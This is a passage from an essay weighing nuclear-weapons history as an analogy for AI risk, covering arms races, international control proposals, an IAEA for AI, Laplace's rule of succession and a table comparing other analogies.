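Concepts can also help people see where the two cases differ. The Modern War Institute at West Point recommends the literature on nuclear deterrence to people who study AI, but warns that a rival's progress may be much harder to judge with AI than with the bomb. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by catching radioactive dust in paper filters, and some officials in Washington still didn't believe it. States probably won't have a similar way to detect a rival's first superintelligence.

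Pessimists can also learn from failures in nuclear history. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This lesson requires the nuclear and AI cases to be more alike than Hatz allows, since it applies only if China would object to such a deal for the same reasons the Soviet Union did in 1946.

The analogy can also widen the range of policies people will discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. The physicist Niels Bohr took the case for international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an American government report then proposed an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived this idea for AI. Like the INF Treaty, the episode shows what is possible, or at least what serious people once thought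 possible.

Hatz's selection criteria favour the analogy. A scholar who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI is unlikely to examine a nuclear case in depth and then recommend a policy, so few such scholars would have met them. The review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but we can't use it to estimate what share of experts find the analogy useful. Hatz also counts it as a lesson whether or not a nuclear policy suits AI, so the analogy may be impossible to refute. Her approach is reasonable for someone looking for ideas, but a forecaster needs evidence that could count against the forecast.

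None of these ways of using nuclear history involves estimating how likely anything is. They can justify studying the IAEA before designing an inspectorate for AI, but not treating that history as proof that AI labs will race or that humanity will survive.

The review shows that many scholars are consistent on this point. Most of those who discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software changes quickly and is hard to monitor, private companies lead AI development, and there has been no shared shock like Hiroshima. These scholars challenge a proposal for restraint by citing much the same differences between nuclear weapons and AI that pessimists cite against the reassurance.

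### Is AI too new for any precedent?

Some pessimists go further and say that AI smarter than people would be unlike anything before it, so no precedent applies. If so, surviving nuclear weapons gives no reason to expect to survive AI, but pessimists also can't appeal to arms races, the enrichment ban or Soares's comparison between training and evolution. They are left without any historical evidence that AI is dangerous. The claim is also hard to test, because someone can dismiss any comparison by imagining an AI so powerful that the comparison no longer holds.

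A narrower claim, that AI is new in a particular respect, is much easier to defend. AI can do office work and electricity and television couldn't, so their failure to replace most office workers is a poor reason to think AI can't. But the history of electricity may still be a good guide to how long companies take to reorganise around a new technology.

Pessimists should also choose their comparisons carefully. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has repeated one in which people lovingly raise a baby chimpanzee that may tear their faces off as an adult. Someone less worried could as easily have chosen a golden retriever puppy. The chimpanzee comparison illustrates how good behaviour might not last, but it provides no evidence that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog. Comparing AI training to evolution has the same problem, since a sceptic could instead compare it to what a child learns while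 growing up. To estimate likelihood from such comparisons, someone would have to collect all the relevant cases, including those that don't support their view.

Nuclear weapons are only one of several common comparisons:

| AI is like | What this suggests | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Slow spread through the whole economy | Electricity has no goals, and engineers understood it |
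| The Industrial Revolution | Great wealth, after decades of stagnant wages | Machines replaced muscle and left people in charge |
| Climate change | A shared danger that needs global agreement | Scientists agree more about the climate, and AI changes faster |
| Arriving aliens | Powerful minds unlike human ones | People build AI and train it on human writing |
| Nuclear fission | A sudden danger that states can limit by guarding scarce inputs | Companies lead the field, and AI can act on its own |

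The most useful comparison depends on the question. Nuclear history is a better guide than the history of electricity to how hostile states bargain over a dangerous technology, but a worse guide to how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published an argument that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities, and that policymakers should also study attempts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. The history of biological weapons is not encouraging for pessimists who want a treaty, because the Soviet Union joined the convention banning them in the 1970s but secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. That convention had no inspections, while the INF Treaty had many, so a pessimist who cites only the INF Treaty is choosing the more encouraging example.

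### One standard for two arguments

Pessimists argue that AI labs will race because nuclear states did, while optimists argue that humanity will survive AI because it survived the bomb. If the whole nuclear era counts as a single case, each argument rests on one success in one chance, so Laplace's rule gives each conclusion a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two in three. Anyone who says that one case is worthless as evidence of survival has to say the same about racing. An optimist who accepts two in three also has to accept a one-in-three chance that humanity won't survive AI.

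To apply nuclear history to AI, we need to ask what caused each outcome and whether AI has the same cause. The superpowers raced mainly because each feared what the other would do with a lead. Most nuclear states did not try to keep up. The seven besides the United States and Russia have only about 14% of today's warheads, and China had only a few hundred for decades. So the precedent for racing comes from the two strongest rivals.

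AI companies have a similar fear of falling behind, and unlike the nuclear powers, they can also make money by getting ahead. Hatz reports that scholars tend to avoid calling this competition an arms race, and often prefer "technology race", because AI has so many uses besides weapons, but this changes the name more than the prediction.

Survival is harder to trace to a cause than racing is. Deterrence, designed checks, scarce material and luck probably all helped, and a nuclear war would very probably have left survivors anyway. Some of these have only weak counterparts in AI. So the nuclear case is weaker evidence that we will survive AI than that we will race to build it, and pessimists can say so without contradicting themselves.

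People can also check the prediction about racing by watching what AI companies do, without using nuclear history. Their leaders have asked Congress to restrain the whole industry, which suggests that they don't expect to slow down alone. OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence against the prediction. Nobody can check in this way whether humanity will survive an AI able to overpower it, so optimists have to rely more on the precedent or find evidence about AI to replace it.

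Pessimists would therefore lose little if they stopped citing the Cold War as proof that AI labs will race. They could still learn from how nuclear races began. The Manhattan Project started partly because people feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Work on the American bomb continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience.
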